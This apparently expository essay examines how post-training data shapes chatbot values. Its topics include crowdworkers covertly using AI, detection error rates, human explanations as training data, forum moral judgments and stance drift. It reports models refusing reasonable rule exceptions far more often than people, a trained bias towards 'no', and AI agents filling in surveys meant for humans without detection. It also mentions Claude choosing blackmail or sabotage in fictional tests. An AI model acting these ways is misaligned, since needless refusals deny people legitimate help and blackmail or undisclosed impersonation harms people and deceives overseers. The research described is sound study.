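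A company that wants more variety could recruit more kinds of raters, as Juzek and Ward suggest and as PRISM did. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for every item, while other datasets often have about three, and found that people frequently disagreed about which reply was better. Existing reward models matched the average human rating less well on the replies people disagreed about.

More raters won't help much if training combines their judgments into a single score. If most people everywhere slightly prefer the river metaphor, a larger pool of raters only makes that preference easier to detect. The same is true of typicality bias, which *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* predicts will persist however much preference data a developer collects.

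Ziaei came close to testing a wider pool by preference-tuning Tulu 3 on survey answers from all 12 countries. Accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, but the spread of answers fell from 0.64 to 0.50 of the human level. The model kept 70% to 87% of the real spread for Western countries but only 11% for Nigeria. It answered almost as if all Nigerians agreed, even though Nigerians had contributed to the training data. A reward designed to match the whole distribution of answers reduced the spread even more on a smaller model, from 0.73 to 0.21.

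Changing the request is easier. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. Among replies with an identifiable main idea, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%, although the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. The man with the worrying friend could ask for several different answers, including one from someone who would tell her today, but he would probably do so only if he suspected that the first answer had left something out.

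## Contractors who use AI to write training data

Schaeffer and colleagues wanted human replies to compare with chatbots' repetitive ones, but suspected that chatbots had written most of the replies they received. A company that buys demonstrations can have the same problem. A contractor can paste the company's prompt into a chatbot and submit the answer, and the company will then store machine-written text as human writing.

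Researchers have measured how often workers on crowdsourcing sites such as Mechanical Turk and Prolific use AI to do their tasks. The public evidence about contractors who train commercial chatbots is mostly their own accounts and some internal documents.

### Summaries of medical papers

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) first measured this in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, about six months after ChatGPT's release. They paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words, a laborious task that a chatbot can do easily. They also had ChatGPT summarize the same abstracts, and trained a small classifier to distinguish its summaries from human ones written for a study that predated ChatGPT. The classifier was right 99% of the time on summaries that weren't in its training data.

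The researchers then applied the classifier to 46 new summaries by 44 workers. It rated 21 of them (46%) as more likely than not to be machine-written, and gave 15 (33%) at least a 98% probability of being machine-written. They therefore estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Because the sample was so small, the confidence intervals for the two figures together span 20% to 61%.

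The researchers had recorded the workers' keystrokes, which the classifier did not use, so they could check its labels against those records. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. This is a weak test, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 30% of human summaries would still pass it about one time in six. Workers had pasted text while writing the other 41, but often from the abstract itself. Pasted text from elsewhere was a better sign of AI use. Of the 13 summaries that involved pasting but overlapped very little with the abstract, the classifier labelled 10 as machine-written.

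A few weeks later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task on Prolific and estimated that about a third of the summaries were machine-written (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries whose writers had pasted text and 9% of the others. The 9% could be false alarms or summaries that people retyped from a chatbot's answer.

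### Requests and barriers

The same researchers then tried to prevent AI use. They divided 720 Prolific workers at random into nine groups, which differed in what the instructions asked and in how easily workers could move text in and out of a chatbot. The classifier gave these estimates of AI use:

| Instructions | No barrier | Abstract shown as an image | Pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
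| Hint that the researchers wanted the worker's own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request and a barrier together cut the estimate by a little over 40%. The hint had almost no effect by itself.

Without any barrier, the direct request not to use AI reduced the share of workers who admitted using ChatGPT from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the classifier's estimate of use fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. Each group had only about 80 people, so these numbers are rough, but the request may have made workers less willing to admit using AI more than it reduced their use. The researchers also identified 31 workers who had finished implausibly fast or had pasted in fragments of ChatGPT's web page, and only 11 of them admitted using it.

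Asking workers directly not to use language models also led them to keep 5.8% fewer of the original abstract's important terms in their summaries, according to the journal version of the study, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*. The researchers found a similar drop among summaries that the classifier labelled human, so the loss of a chatbot's help doesn't fully explain it. They suspect that workers became reluctant to reuse phrases from the abstract.

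Machine-written summaries kept more of the important terms than human ones (40% compared with 31%), but they were much more similar to one another. A client who judges each summary separately would therefore have reason to prefer the machine-written ones, and would notice the similarity only by comparing many of them.

### Four people on one site, 41 on another

More recent figures vary widely between sites. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. They suspected people of using AI if they copied a question and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. They flagged four of 50 people on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (84%).

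Participants on Mechanical Turk and Prolific both earned $1.25, so the amount of pay can't explain the difference in AI use. The sites attract different people and police them differently. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so a few people may have been operating many accounts. The 8% rate on Prolific doesn't show that AI use there has fallen since 2023, because the earlier workers were summarizing medical research, which is much more tedious than giving an opinion.

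Xu and Malkin also disabled pasting for another 51 people on Mechanical Turk. They estimated that at least 27.5% of this group may still have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about how companies should combine personal data. Disabling pasting probably reduced AI use, but many people who couldn't paste an answer didn't write a thoughtful one instead.

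### What participants admit and researchers notice

Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, found that 34% of their participants reported having used a language model to help answer open questions in surveys. That doesn't mean models wrote 34% of the answers. Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, an article from Stanford's business school about the same research, reports that about a quarter of the roughly 800 participants used AI sometimes and fewer than a tenth did so very often. The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts, and many also used AI when they found the instructions unclear.

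In Xu and Malkin's study, none of the 150 people on Prolific admitted using AI, although records of copying and pasting suggested that five of them had. The researchers had promised that admitting it wouldn't affect anyone's chances of joining future studies, but some people may still have kept quiet.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers rather than workers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed AI use. This counts researchers, so it doesn't measure how much of the text was machine-written. Some of the other 56 may have missed it. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed it.

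How these researchers handled AI use matters for training data because 38 of the 100 had used crowdsourcing to train models. Of the 44 who noticed AI use, 25 excluded the suspect answers, but six kept them without any special treatment. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of this survey.

### Dismissals on OpenAI's projects

The contractors who work on ChatGPT are closer to the people who write demonstrations, but nobody has published a measurement of their AI use. For the 404 Media report on dismissals, Cox spoke to three people on OpenAI's projects. One said that colleagues use AI "all the time" and that doing so is the surest way to lose the job quickly. Another admitted using it, blaming a lack of joy in the work, and supplied what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

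Two of the three worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done this. OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document Cox obtained. Even a hundred dismissals would be 1% of that number, and we don't know how many contractors use AI without being caught.

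A contractor who rates ChatGPT's replies could ask another chatbot which of two replies is better, then submit only a score. Preference tuning would then use the chatbot's judgment, and reviewers would have no prose to check for signs of AI use.

Another internal document tells the people who review contractors' work how to check for AI use. It bars them from using AI themselves, including the writing assistant Grammarly, or detection software, which it calls unreliable. They are told to judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work rather than rely on a single clue. Contractors told Cox that the clues include repeated words, heavy use of dashes and very fast work. The document also forbids reviewers to tell contractors why they are under suspicion, since that would help them hide their AI use. But this also makes it hard for innocent contractors to answer an accusation.

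### Errors in detection

The document's distrust of detection software has some support. In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) asked language models to identify machine-written answers in seven surveys. Four of the surveys were from 2021, before ChatGPT, so the researchers assumed that people had written all the answers in them and counted any that were flagged as false alarms. GPT-3.5, the best of the models, flagged 6.2% of the 2021 answers on average and 30.6% of those from the three later surveys. GPT-4 flagged 42% of the 2021 answers and 54% of the later ones.

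Turning such figures into an estimate requires two error rates. If m is the true share of machine-written answers, s is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of human answers that it wrongly flags, then

share flagged = s × m + f × (1 − m)

and therefore

m = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

The true share of machine-written answers in the later surveys would be 26% if GPT-3.5 detected all of them, and 45% if it detected only 60%. Zhang, Katoh and Pei couldn't measure its detection rate on real answers, because nobody knew which of the later ones were machine-written. They were also unsure of its false alarm rate, which ranged from 1% to 14% across the four older surveys and could have been different in the later ones because they covered different subjects.

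Errors that average out in an estimate can still lead to people losing their jobs. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of the contractors who use AI and wrongly suspects 6% of those who don't. If 80 of 1,000 contractors use AI, the reviewer will catch 64 of them and suspect 55 innocent people, so nearly half of the accusations will be false. If 400 use AI, the reviewer will catch 320 and wrongly suspect 36, so about a tenth of the accusations will be false. Reviewing several pieces of each contractor's work helps if the reviewer's mistakes are independent. It won't help a contractor who always writes formally and likes dashes, because the reviewer will make the same mistake each time.

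Speed is also an unreliable sign of AI use. Of the 44 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had noticed AI use, 28 had relied on speed. In the Prolific experiment with nine groups, people who admitted using AI finished the summary 22% faster than the rest. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took longer (a median of about ten minutes, compared with six), though the difference could be due to chance. Two people who read the survey answers without seeing the paste records missed 11 of the participants whom Xu and Malkin's tests had flagged, and suspected six whom the tests had not flagged.

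Paste records may soon be less useful. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin gave the survey to AI agents that can fill in web forms by themselves. Google's Gemini refused all 90 times because the consent form called for human answers. Anthropic's Claude refused all 30 times when the survey included a request not to use AI, but otherwise completed it 35 times out of 60, without triggering any of the events that normally accompany typing or pasting. For now, the missing keystrokes would make such an agent detectable, but software that imitated typing more closely would not be detectable this way.

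### A chatbot's opinion under a contractor's name

Suppose a contractor thinks the café owner's friend should speak up tonight. Because the task pays a fixed fee, the contractor saves time by pasting the question into a chatbot, which gives two viewpoints and no advice. If the contractor submits this reply, the dataset will present the chatbot's answer as a person's, and training on such replies can pass the chatbot's values to the new model.

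Suspected AI users answered Xu and Malkin's survey differently from other participants. To check that participants were paying attention, the researchers asked whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspected AI users, 16 named a scientist, such as Alan Turing or Albert Einstein, compared with only one of the other 153 participants. The others most often chose someone from their own lives, such as a relative who had died. Another question was about how drone operators should handle people's data. A request to delete the data appeared in about 30% of the other participants' answers and 11% of the suspected AI answers. The suspected AI answers covered a median of four points, compared with one for the others, but resembled one another more closely.

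Zhang, Xu and Alvero compared human answers from three studies that predated ChatGPT with answers they generated with language models. The models' answers were more uniform and more positive, particularly when they described social groups. Zulkey reports that the human answers were more concrete and emotional, and contained more dehumanizing language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. A company that wants a courteous assistant may not want that language in its training data. But anyone who treated the machine-written answers as a record of what people think would underestimate how much hostility there is.

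The researchers generated these answers themselves, so the comparison may exaggerate what happens when real participants use AI. Janet Xu, one of the researchers, distinguishes people who ask a model to help them express an opinion they already hold from people who take the opinion from the model. If a contractor types "tell him to speak up tonight, but make it sound kinder", the reply will still contain the contractor's advice. Detection software can't reliably distinguish these two uses.

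A contractor's use of AI also matters less when the client's guidelines dictate which position to take, because a chatbot that follows the guidelines will take the same position as a contractor who follows them. AI use changes the data most when the client has asked contractors for their own judgment, which is also when the client has the most reason to pay a person.

Even a few chatbot answers that contractors submit secretly may be harmful, although developers deliberately train on a great deal of machine-written text. When developers generate the text themselves, they choose the model, know which replies it wrote, and can check its opinions beforehand. They can't do any of this when they don't know that a contractor used a chatbot.

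### Whether contamination fades

A constructed example shows how far undisclosed AI use could shift a model's stances. Suppose a client wants contractors' own views on contested questions. When contractors write for themselves, they take a neutral position 40% of the time. An outside chatbot is neutral 80% of the time, and contractors use it for 40% of the replies they submit. The neutral share of the data is then

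0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 80% = 56%

A model that reproduced this data exactly would be neutral 56% of the time, 16 percentage points more often than the people who supposedly wrote it.

Now suppose the company releases this model, hires contractors for another round, and they use the new model in place of the outside one. The neutral share falls to

0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 56% = 46.4%

If each later round uses the model from the round before, the gap shrinks to 40% of its previous size each round, from 16 points to 6.4 and then to about 2.6. The data approach the contractors' own figure of 40% because the contractors still write most of the replies themselves. If they wrote only a tenth of the replies, the gap would shrink by just a tenth per round.

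Contamination persists if contractors keep using the outside chatbot. This seems likely, since people tend to use whichever chatbot they already know, and many contractors never learn who the client is. It also persists if training exaggerates the majority position or makes models more neutral than their data, as some post-training methods might. The last column of the table assumes that contractors switch to the newest model and that training always makes each model ten points more neutral than its data.

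| Round of data | Outside chatbot every time | Newest model each time | Newest model, with training adding 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| 2 | 56% | 46.4% | 50.4% |
| 3 | 56% | 42.6% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 56% | 41.0% | 47.3% |
| Eventually | 56% | 40% | 46.7% |

In the last column, the data settle at 46.7% neutral and the model at 56.7%, even though nobody has used the outside chatbot since the first round.

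The example assumes that contractors use AI equally often for every kind of question. They may use it more for difficult moral questions, since survey participants said they turned to AI when they couldn't find the words or didn't understand what the researchers wanted. If contractors used the outside chatbot for 70% of their replies to such questions, 68% of all replies to those questions would be neutral. The overall rate of AI use could therefore understate its effect on values.

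Reviewers can remove some of the contamination. If they delete 80% of the machine-written replies and 6% of the human ones, the first round of data becomes about 45% neutral instead of 56%. This assumes that their mistakes don't depend on a reply's position. If they mistake careful, balanced human replies for a chatbot's and delete them, the remaining data will make contractors look more opinionated than they are.

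### Machine-written text on the web

Developers who turn to the web for people's opinions will also find machine-written text there. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that developers use to train base models. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. Since January 2025 the overall share has risen by about eight percentage points a year, nearly twice as fast as in the previous two years.

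The researchers combined two detectors and corrected for their errors. Like Zhang, Katoh and Pei, they estimated false alarms from text written before ChatGPT. They also tested the detectors on texts of known origin to measure how much machine-written text the detectors missed.

The correction matters because another recent estimate is much lower. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI writing on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages that Common Crawl collected in July 2026. The figure was 35% among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, but according to Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages have a date that software can read. Bestvater and colleagues used one of the same detectors as Visokay and colleagues, but did not adjust for the AI pages it missed. If missed pages alone explained the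 gap between 10% and 33%, the detector would have to miss about seven in ten AI pages. The teams' choice of pages probably also explains some of the gap, since Visokay and colleagues left out any page with fewer than 500 characters of main text.

We can't infer from either figure what share of the opinions on the web come from a model, because both count pages rather than words and include pages that a person wrote and a chatbot edited. AI text is also unevenly spread. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it appears on 30% of .com pages but only about 6% of .gov and .edu pages. It is more common on obscure sites (27.5%) than on the sites that others link to most (11.6%). They don't give a separate figure for forums, so we can't tell how many people who give advice there have asked a chatbot first.

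A developer who wants to avoid machine-written text can train only on older web pages, which Common Crawl has archived since 2008. That would exclude nearly all chatbot text, but also everything people have written since 2022, including their opinions about chatbots.

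## Paying people to explain their decisions

Contractors who advise the man to warn his friend about her café may value honesty or may just want him to avoid blame. The difference would matter if she could never find out that he had doubts, but a model trained only on their advice has no examples of either reason. A client can try to provide such examples by also paying people to explain their decisions.

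### A cent over the limit

In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) tested whether such explanations make models less likely to apply a rule where most people would bend it. In one of their ten scenarios, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and tells you not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs $10.01. Of the people shown this price, 92.3% bought the flour, while language models almost always refused.

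Each scenario combines a policy with a reason to break it, and comes in six versions. The flour costs between $10.01 and $25. A pizza chain delivers within 10 miles, but the customer lives between 10.01 and 25 miles away. A shirt company accepts returns only in original condition, but the customer's shirt arrived torn, rumpled or damaged in some other way.

In December 2024, the researchers recruited 303 Americans on Prolific. Each person answered a randomly chosen version of each of the ten scenarios, so about 50 people judged each version. They chose yes or no, then explained their choice. They received $2.73 for a median of just under 11 minutes' work, or about $15 an hour. In the torn shirt scenario, 72.7% agreed to take the shirt back, and one person wrote, "If it wasn't their fault, they shouldn't be held financially responsible".

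People considered how far a request broke the policy. While 59.6% delivered the pizza to the customer 10.01 miles away, only 9.4% did so for the one 25 miles away. The 13 models tested seldom made such distinctions. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 versions, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may be more flexible.

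### Instructions, answers and explanations

The researchers first tried changing the prompt. When told to use a particular ethical theory, GPT-4o usually reached the same decision and gave a new justification for it. It refused to buy the $10.01 flour under consequentialism because the friend might be upset, under duty-based ethics because the friend had given an instruction, and under virtue ethics because spending the extra cent would be a small breach of integrity. Asking a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, to write out moral reasoning before answering only reduced the average gap between its refusal rate and people's from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

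They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the workers' responses, with a separate model for each scenario. Some models learned from the yes-or-no answers alone and others from the answers followed by the explanations. These are the average gaps from people's refusal rates, in percentage points:

| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
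| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

Even a perfect model would show a gap of about five points, because a sample of 50 people gives only a rough estimate of how often people in general would refuse.

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that models may need to learn how people decide as well as what they decide. GPT-4o's results support this, since 50 answers with explanations helped it more than 303 without. Gemini's results do not, and they come from a fairer comparison because the same 303 people supplied both of its training sets. Answers without explanations worked slightly better for Gemini. GPT-4o's results also cover only four scenarios for answers alone and five for answers with explanations, because OpenAI's platform rejected the other training sets under its usage policies.

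The tests on new scenarios are more informative than those on familiar ones, because on familiar scenarios the researchers compared each model with the same people whose answers it was trained on. GPT-4o models trained on the explanations for a single scenario, such as the one about flour, came much closer to people's decisions on the others. To check whether the models had only become more lenient, the researchers shuffled the six versions of each scenario and compared the refusal rates again. The models matched people better when the versions were in their original order, so they had also become more sensitive to how serious the violation was. Oddly, Gemini did better on new scenarios than on familiar ones, perhaps because averaging over several fine-tuned models cancelled out some of their errors.

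If explanations do help, they don't help by giving the model time to think. The training examples put "Yes" or "No" first, and the researchers counted only the first word of each reply. For a scenario x and the answer "yes", the loss is

loss = −log p(yes | x) − log p(explanation | x, yes)

Training on answers alone uses only the first term. The second term can change the model's decision only indirectly, through the weights that both terms adjust. Learning to predict "It's only a penny more" may make the model more responsive to the size of the overspend, or the casual wording may make it sound less like a customer service agent and more like an ordinary shopper, who would buy the flour. A researcher could test the second possibility by training a model on explanations written in the same casual style but unrelated to the decision.

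A model can match these 303 people and still decide badly. None of them would have had to pay for the shirt in one scenario or answer to the bank for the loan in another. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues point out that professionals might follow policy more closely, people in other countries might decide differently, and strictness may be better where an exception has serious legal consequences.

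### A bias towards "no"

In all ten scenarios, "yes" means breaking the policy and "no" means following it. A model that tends to answer "no" to everything would therefore appear to follow rules strictly.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that tendency in most of the models they tested. The researchers worded everyday dilemmas, adapted from a Reddit forum, in two opposite ways. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the difference between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for four models. Such a model may answer no both when the man asks whether to tell his friend about his doubts and when he asks whether to keep quiet.

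The models also had an exaggerated omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. The models chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

To find the source of these biases, the researchers compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the version tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly, while the base model and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on people's responses in psychology experiments, did not. The biases therefore apparently come from something in chatbot training, not from fine-tuning in general. Maier blames efforts to make the model behave as the company and its users thought a chatbot should.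 The comparison can't show which of the demonstrations, guidelines and ratings behind the chatbot version was responsible, because it didn't test them separately and covered only one family of models.

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues did not reverse their questions or test base models, so some of the rigidity they found may be this bias towards "no". Their fine-tuning may have worked partly by removing the bias, which would also explain why Gemini needed only answers without explanations. Asking a reversed question, such as "Do you refuse the return?", would help to separate the bias from a strict attitude to rules.

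Chatbot training makes models worse at predicting people in some situations, but not all. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with their tuned versions on 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games. In one game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round. The researchers gave each model the game so far and correlated the probability it assigned to "accept" with what the person did. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Asking the models to predict what a human would do made no real difference.

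In one-round games, however, tuned models won about four times as often as base models, and did better on choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches models the behaviour people approve of, which is a fair guide to a first move against a stranger but a poor one once people start returning favours and taking revenge. The man and his friend have years of such history. But the people in these games were dealing with language models, often without knowing it, so the results may not extend to friendships.

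### Reasons given afterwards

People often settle on a choice before they look for reasons, and the order of the questions in the exceptions experiment encouraged this. Someone who refuses to deliver a pizza 25 miles away might explain that the address is outside the delivery area. An address 10.01 miles away is also outside it, but most people delivered there. The explanation is an acceptable reason to refuse, but it omits the distance, which evidently affected people's decisions.

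An explanation can also leave out a motive the writer would rather not mention. Suppose most people buy the $10.01 flour because they don't want to face their friend empty-handed, but write that a penny doesn't matter. A model that learned from their explanations would predict that they would also go a cent over the limit for a stranger who ordered through a delivery app. Many of them might not, if they weren't afraid of disappointing the stranger. Their explanations would still teach the model which reasons people accept, which may be all a client needs for a shop assistant, but they would be less useful to someone who wanted to know how people decide.

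Researchers who want a record of how people make decisions can ask them to think aloud as they decide. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026) used such records in an automated search for mathematical models of human decisions. Adding them to data on people's choices improved the models' predictions and led the search to different kinds of model. Thinking aloud therefore reveals something that choices alone do not, although people may still censor themselves when they know someone is listening.

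Commissioned reasoning is usually tidier than spontaneous reasoning. Contractors who write reasoning traces for chatbots have to show a line of thought that leads to the right answer, so they are likely to leave out their false starts. If they secretly ask a chatbot to write the explanation, it will probably be tidier still. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared students' spoken reasoning during computer tutoring with continuations written by a model, and found the model's versions too coherent, wordy and confident.

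### Arguments on a forum

People also explain their moral judgments without a client asking them to. On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, users describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. As *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) explains, commenters reply with a standard code, such as NTA ("Not the Asshole") or ESH ("Everyone Sucks Here"). Many add their reasons. If the man had already told his friend that her café would fail, he could ask the forum whether he had been wrong, and strangers would argue about it.

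Commenters write for an audience, so the reasons they give may be more persuasive than accurate about how they reached their verdicts. But threads also preserve disagreement. The SCRUPLES dataset contains 625,000 judgments of 32,000 dilemmas from the forum, and many of those dilemmas divided people sharply, according to *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026).

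In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested models on this kind of text. They collected posts from the second half of 2024 and had GPT-4o-mini retell them without the forum's jargon. To make it harder for models to rely on memorized threads, they kept only the 7.2% of retellings that GPT-4o-mini never recognized as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments and reasons. Each model judged every dilemma as many times as people had.

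The best individual models called the behaviour acceptable at rates that differed from the human rate by an average of 25 percentage points. The gap was about 34 points where people were almost evenly divided. In those cases, even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

The models and people also gave different reasons. Russo and colleagues used a language model to extract the values mentioned in each reason and, with help from human annotators, grouped them into 60 types. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Nine of the ten were the same. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. When the researchers gave models sets of values that people commonly mention on a given topic, the match with human judgments improved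 by 64.3%.

Part of this gap may come from comparing one model's repeated answers with comments by dozens of different people, since one person who answered the same question 30 times would also repeat themselves. The researchers also tested a panel of different models, which came only three points closer to people's judgments. They did not compare base models with tuned ones, so the results don't show whether post-training narrowed the models' reasons.

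Forum text can also serve as training data. Sabri and Bsher (2023), in *AITA Generating Moral Judgements of the Crowd with Reasoning*, set out to train text generators on the forum's comments to produce verdicts with reasons. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanLM*, tried to predict what a particular person would write, using several kinds of public text, including about 46,000 Reddit replies on personal problems. Their model first predicts the person's beliefs, goals, values, emotions, stance and communication style, then writes the reply. During training, a second model scores both the predictions and the reply against what the person actually wrote.

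This method matched real replies 16.3% better, in relative terms, than the best alternatives, which included training a model to imitate the replies. In a live test, 111 people answered a Reddit post and then read the models' predictions. About 56% found this model's prediction mostly similar or nearly identical to their own reply, compared with 45% for the best alternative. But the second model scores the guesses only by whether they fit the finished text, so a guess that someone felt sorry for the friend could score highly even if that person only wanted to sound kind.

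### Solutions in a familiar style

For mathematics and other tasks with a right answer, human explanations have worked less well as training data. In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) trained two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B, on up to 1,000 problems at a time, with solutions written either by people or by a stronger model. Before this training, Mistral solved 41.3% of a set of school mathematics problems. Training on human solutions raised this to 43.4%, compared with 59.7% for GPT-4's solutions and 58.6% for Claude's. Human explanations could also damage other skills. Mistral's score on the mathematics problems fell to 25.8% after it trained on people's explanations of common-sense questions, but rose to 46.2% after it trained on GPT-4's explanations of the same questions.

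The researchers suspected that the small models found machine-written solutions more familiar. They measured this with perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Before training began, machine-written solutions had much lower perplexity than human ones. Extra detail couldn't explain the whole advantage of the machine-written solutions. When GPT-4 expanded the human solutions into detailed steps, they became much longer than its own, but Mistral scored only 50.6% after training on them.

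More recent work at Anthropic suggests that explanations can matter a great deal even when no person writes them. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from choosing blackmail or sabotage in fictional tests. They first trained it on about 10,000 machine-written examples in which the assistant resisted a similar temptation, which reduced the rate of bad behaviour from 22% to 15%. They then produced replies that also discussed the ethics of the choice, and training on the best set of these reduced the rate to about 3%.

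A much smaller dataset, in which Claude advised users about their own dilemmas, worked equally well. The most important step in making it was the last, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes the values the company wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate was 19%. So reasons helped teach behaviour here, as they did for GPT-4o in the exceptions experiment. But these reasons came from a model following a company's document, so they are not evidence of how people reason about blackmail.

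The same caution applies to scores in mathematics. One problem Ren and colleagues used is to find the distance between the points (0, 15) and (8, 0). The human solution applies the distance formula, then adds a shortcut: 8 and 15 are the short sides of a well-known right triangle, so the answer must be 17. GPT-4's solution uses only the formula. On algebra problems, Mistral scored 30.2% after training on solutions like GPT-4's and 20.6% after training on human ones. Someone who wanted to know how people solve such problems would still learn more from the human solution, because people sometimes solve them by recognizing a familiar triangle.

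When a question has no right answer, another language model often scores the reply. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that these judges strongly favoured machine-written replies over human ones. Yet giving a judge a human-written reply for reference generally brought its choices closer to those of human raters, so the human replies contained something useful that the judges undervalued.

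People and models can also reach correct answers in different ways. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) compared written reasoning from both and found that each broke problems into parts more often when they answered correctly. But logical coherence took up a larger share of people's reasoning when they were right than when they were wrong, and the reverse was true for models.

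## Tracing a model's values to its post-training data

Asking a finished chatbot about immigration shows what position it takes, but not where that position came from. Its makers may have trained it on replies that took the same position, hired raters who preferred that position, or started from a base model that already favored it. Researchers can separate these possibilities by saving copies of a model during training and questioning each one, or by training identical base models on different data.

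### How to measure a change of stance

Bhatia and colleagues took their questions from PRISM, a dataset whose raters had started conversations about values and controversial subjects. They had GPT-4o rephrase the raters' prompts as questions, sorted them by subject, and kept 11 subjects on which people disagree, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. After removing questions of fact, they drew 50 questions at random from each subject, for a total of 550.

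Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each reply supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The topic is what counts, not the wording of the question, so a "yes" to "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" opposes immigration. The stance distribution for a topic T is the average of these probabilities:

v(T)ₛ = average of p(s | x, y, T) over all questions x on the topic and all replies y

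Here s can be support, neutral or oppose, so v(T) consists of three numbers that add up to 1. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 replies and agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 92%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the same label as GPT-4o to 93% of 25,000 replies.

Drift magnitude is the change in one of the three numbers between two points in training, t and t′:

Mₛ(t, t′) = v(T)ₛ at t′ − v(T)ₛ at t

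Drift time is the fraction of training that passes before the number comes close to its highest or lowest value:

ηₛ(t, t′) = steps until v(T)ₛ is within the 95% confidence interval of its extreme / total steps

For example, if a model's neutral share on immigration rose from 30% to 68%, the drift magnitude would be 0.38. If the share came within range of its peak after 90 of 1,000 steps, the drift time would be 0.09.

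### Real prompts and machine-written replies

The researchers fine-tuned four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. One training set was the English part of WildChat, with about 256,000 examples. The other was Alpaca, with about 47,000 examples that an OpenAI model generated from 175 instructions and answers written by people.

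Training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's neutral share on immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Training on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 but the support share by 0.15. The other models also changed early in training, usually more on WildChat than on Alpaca.

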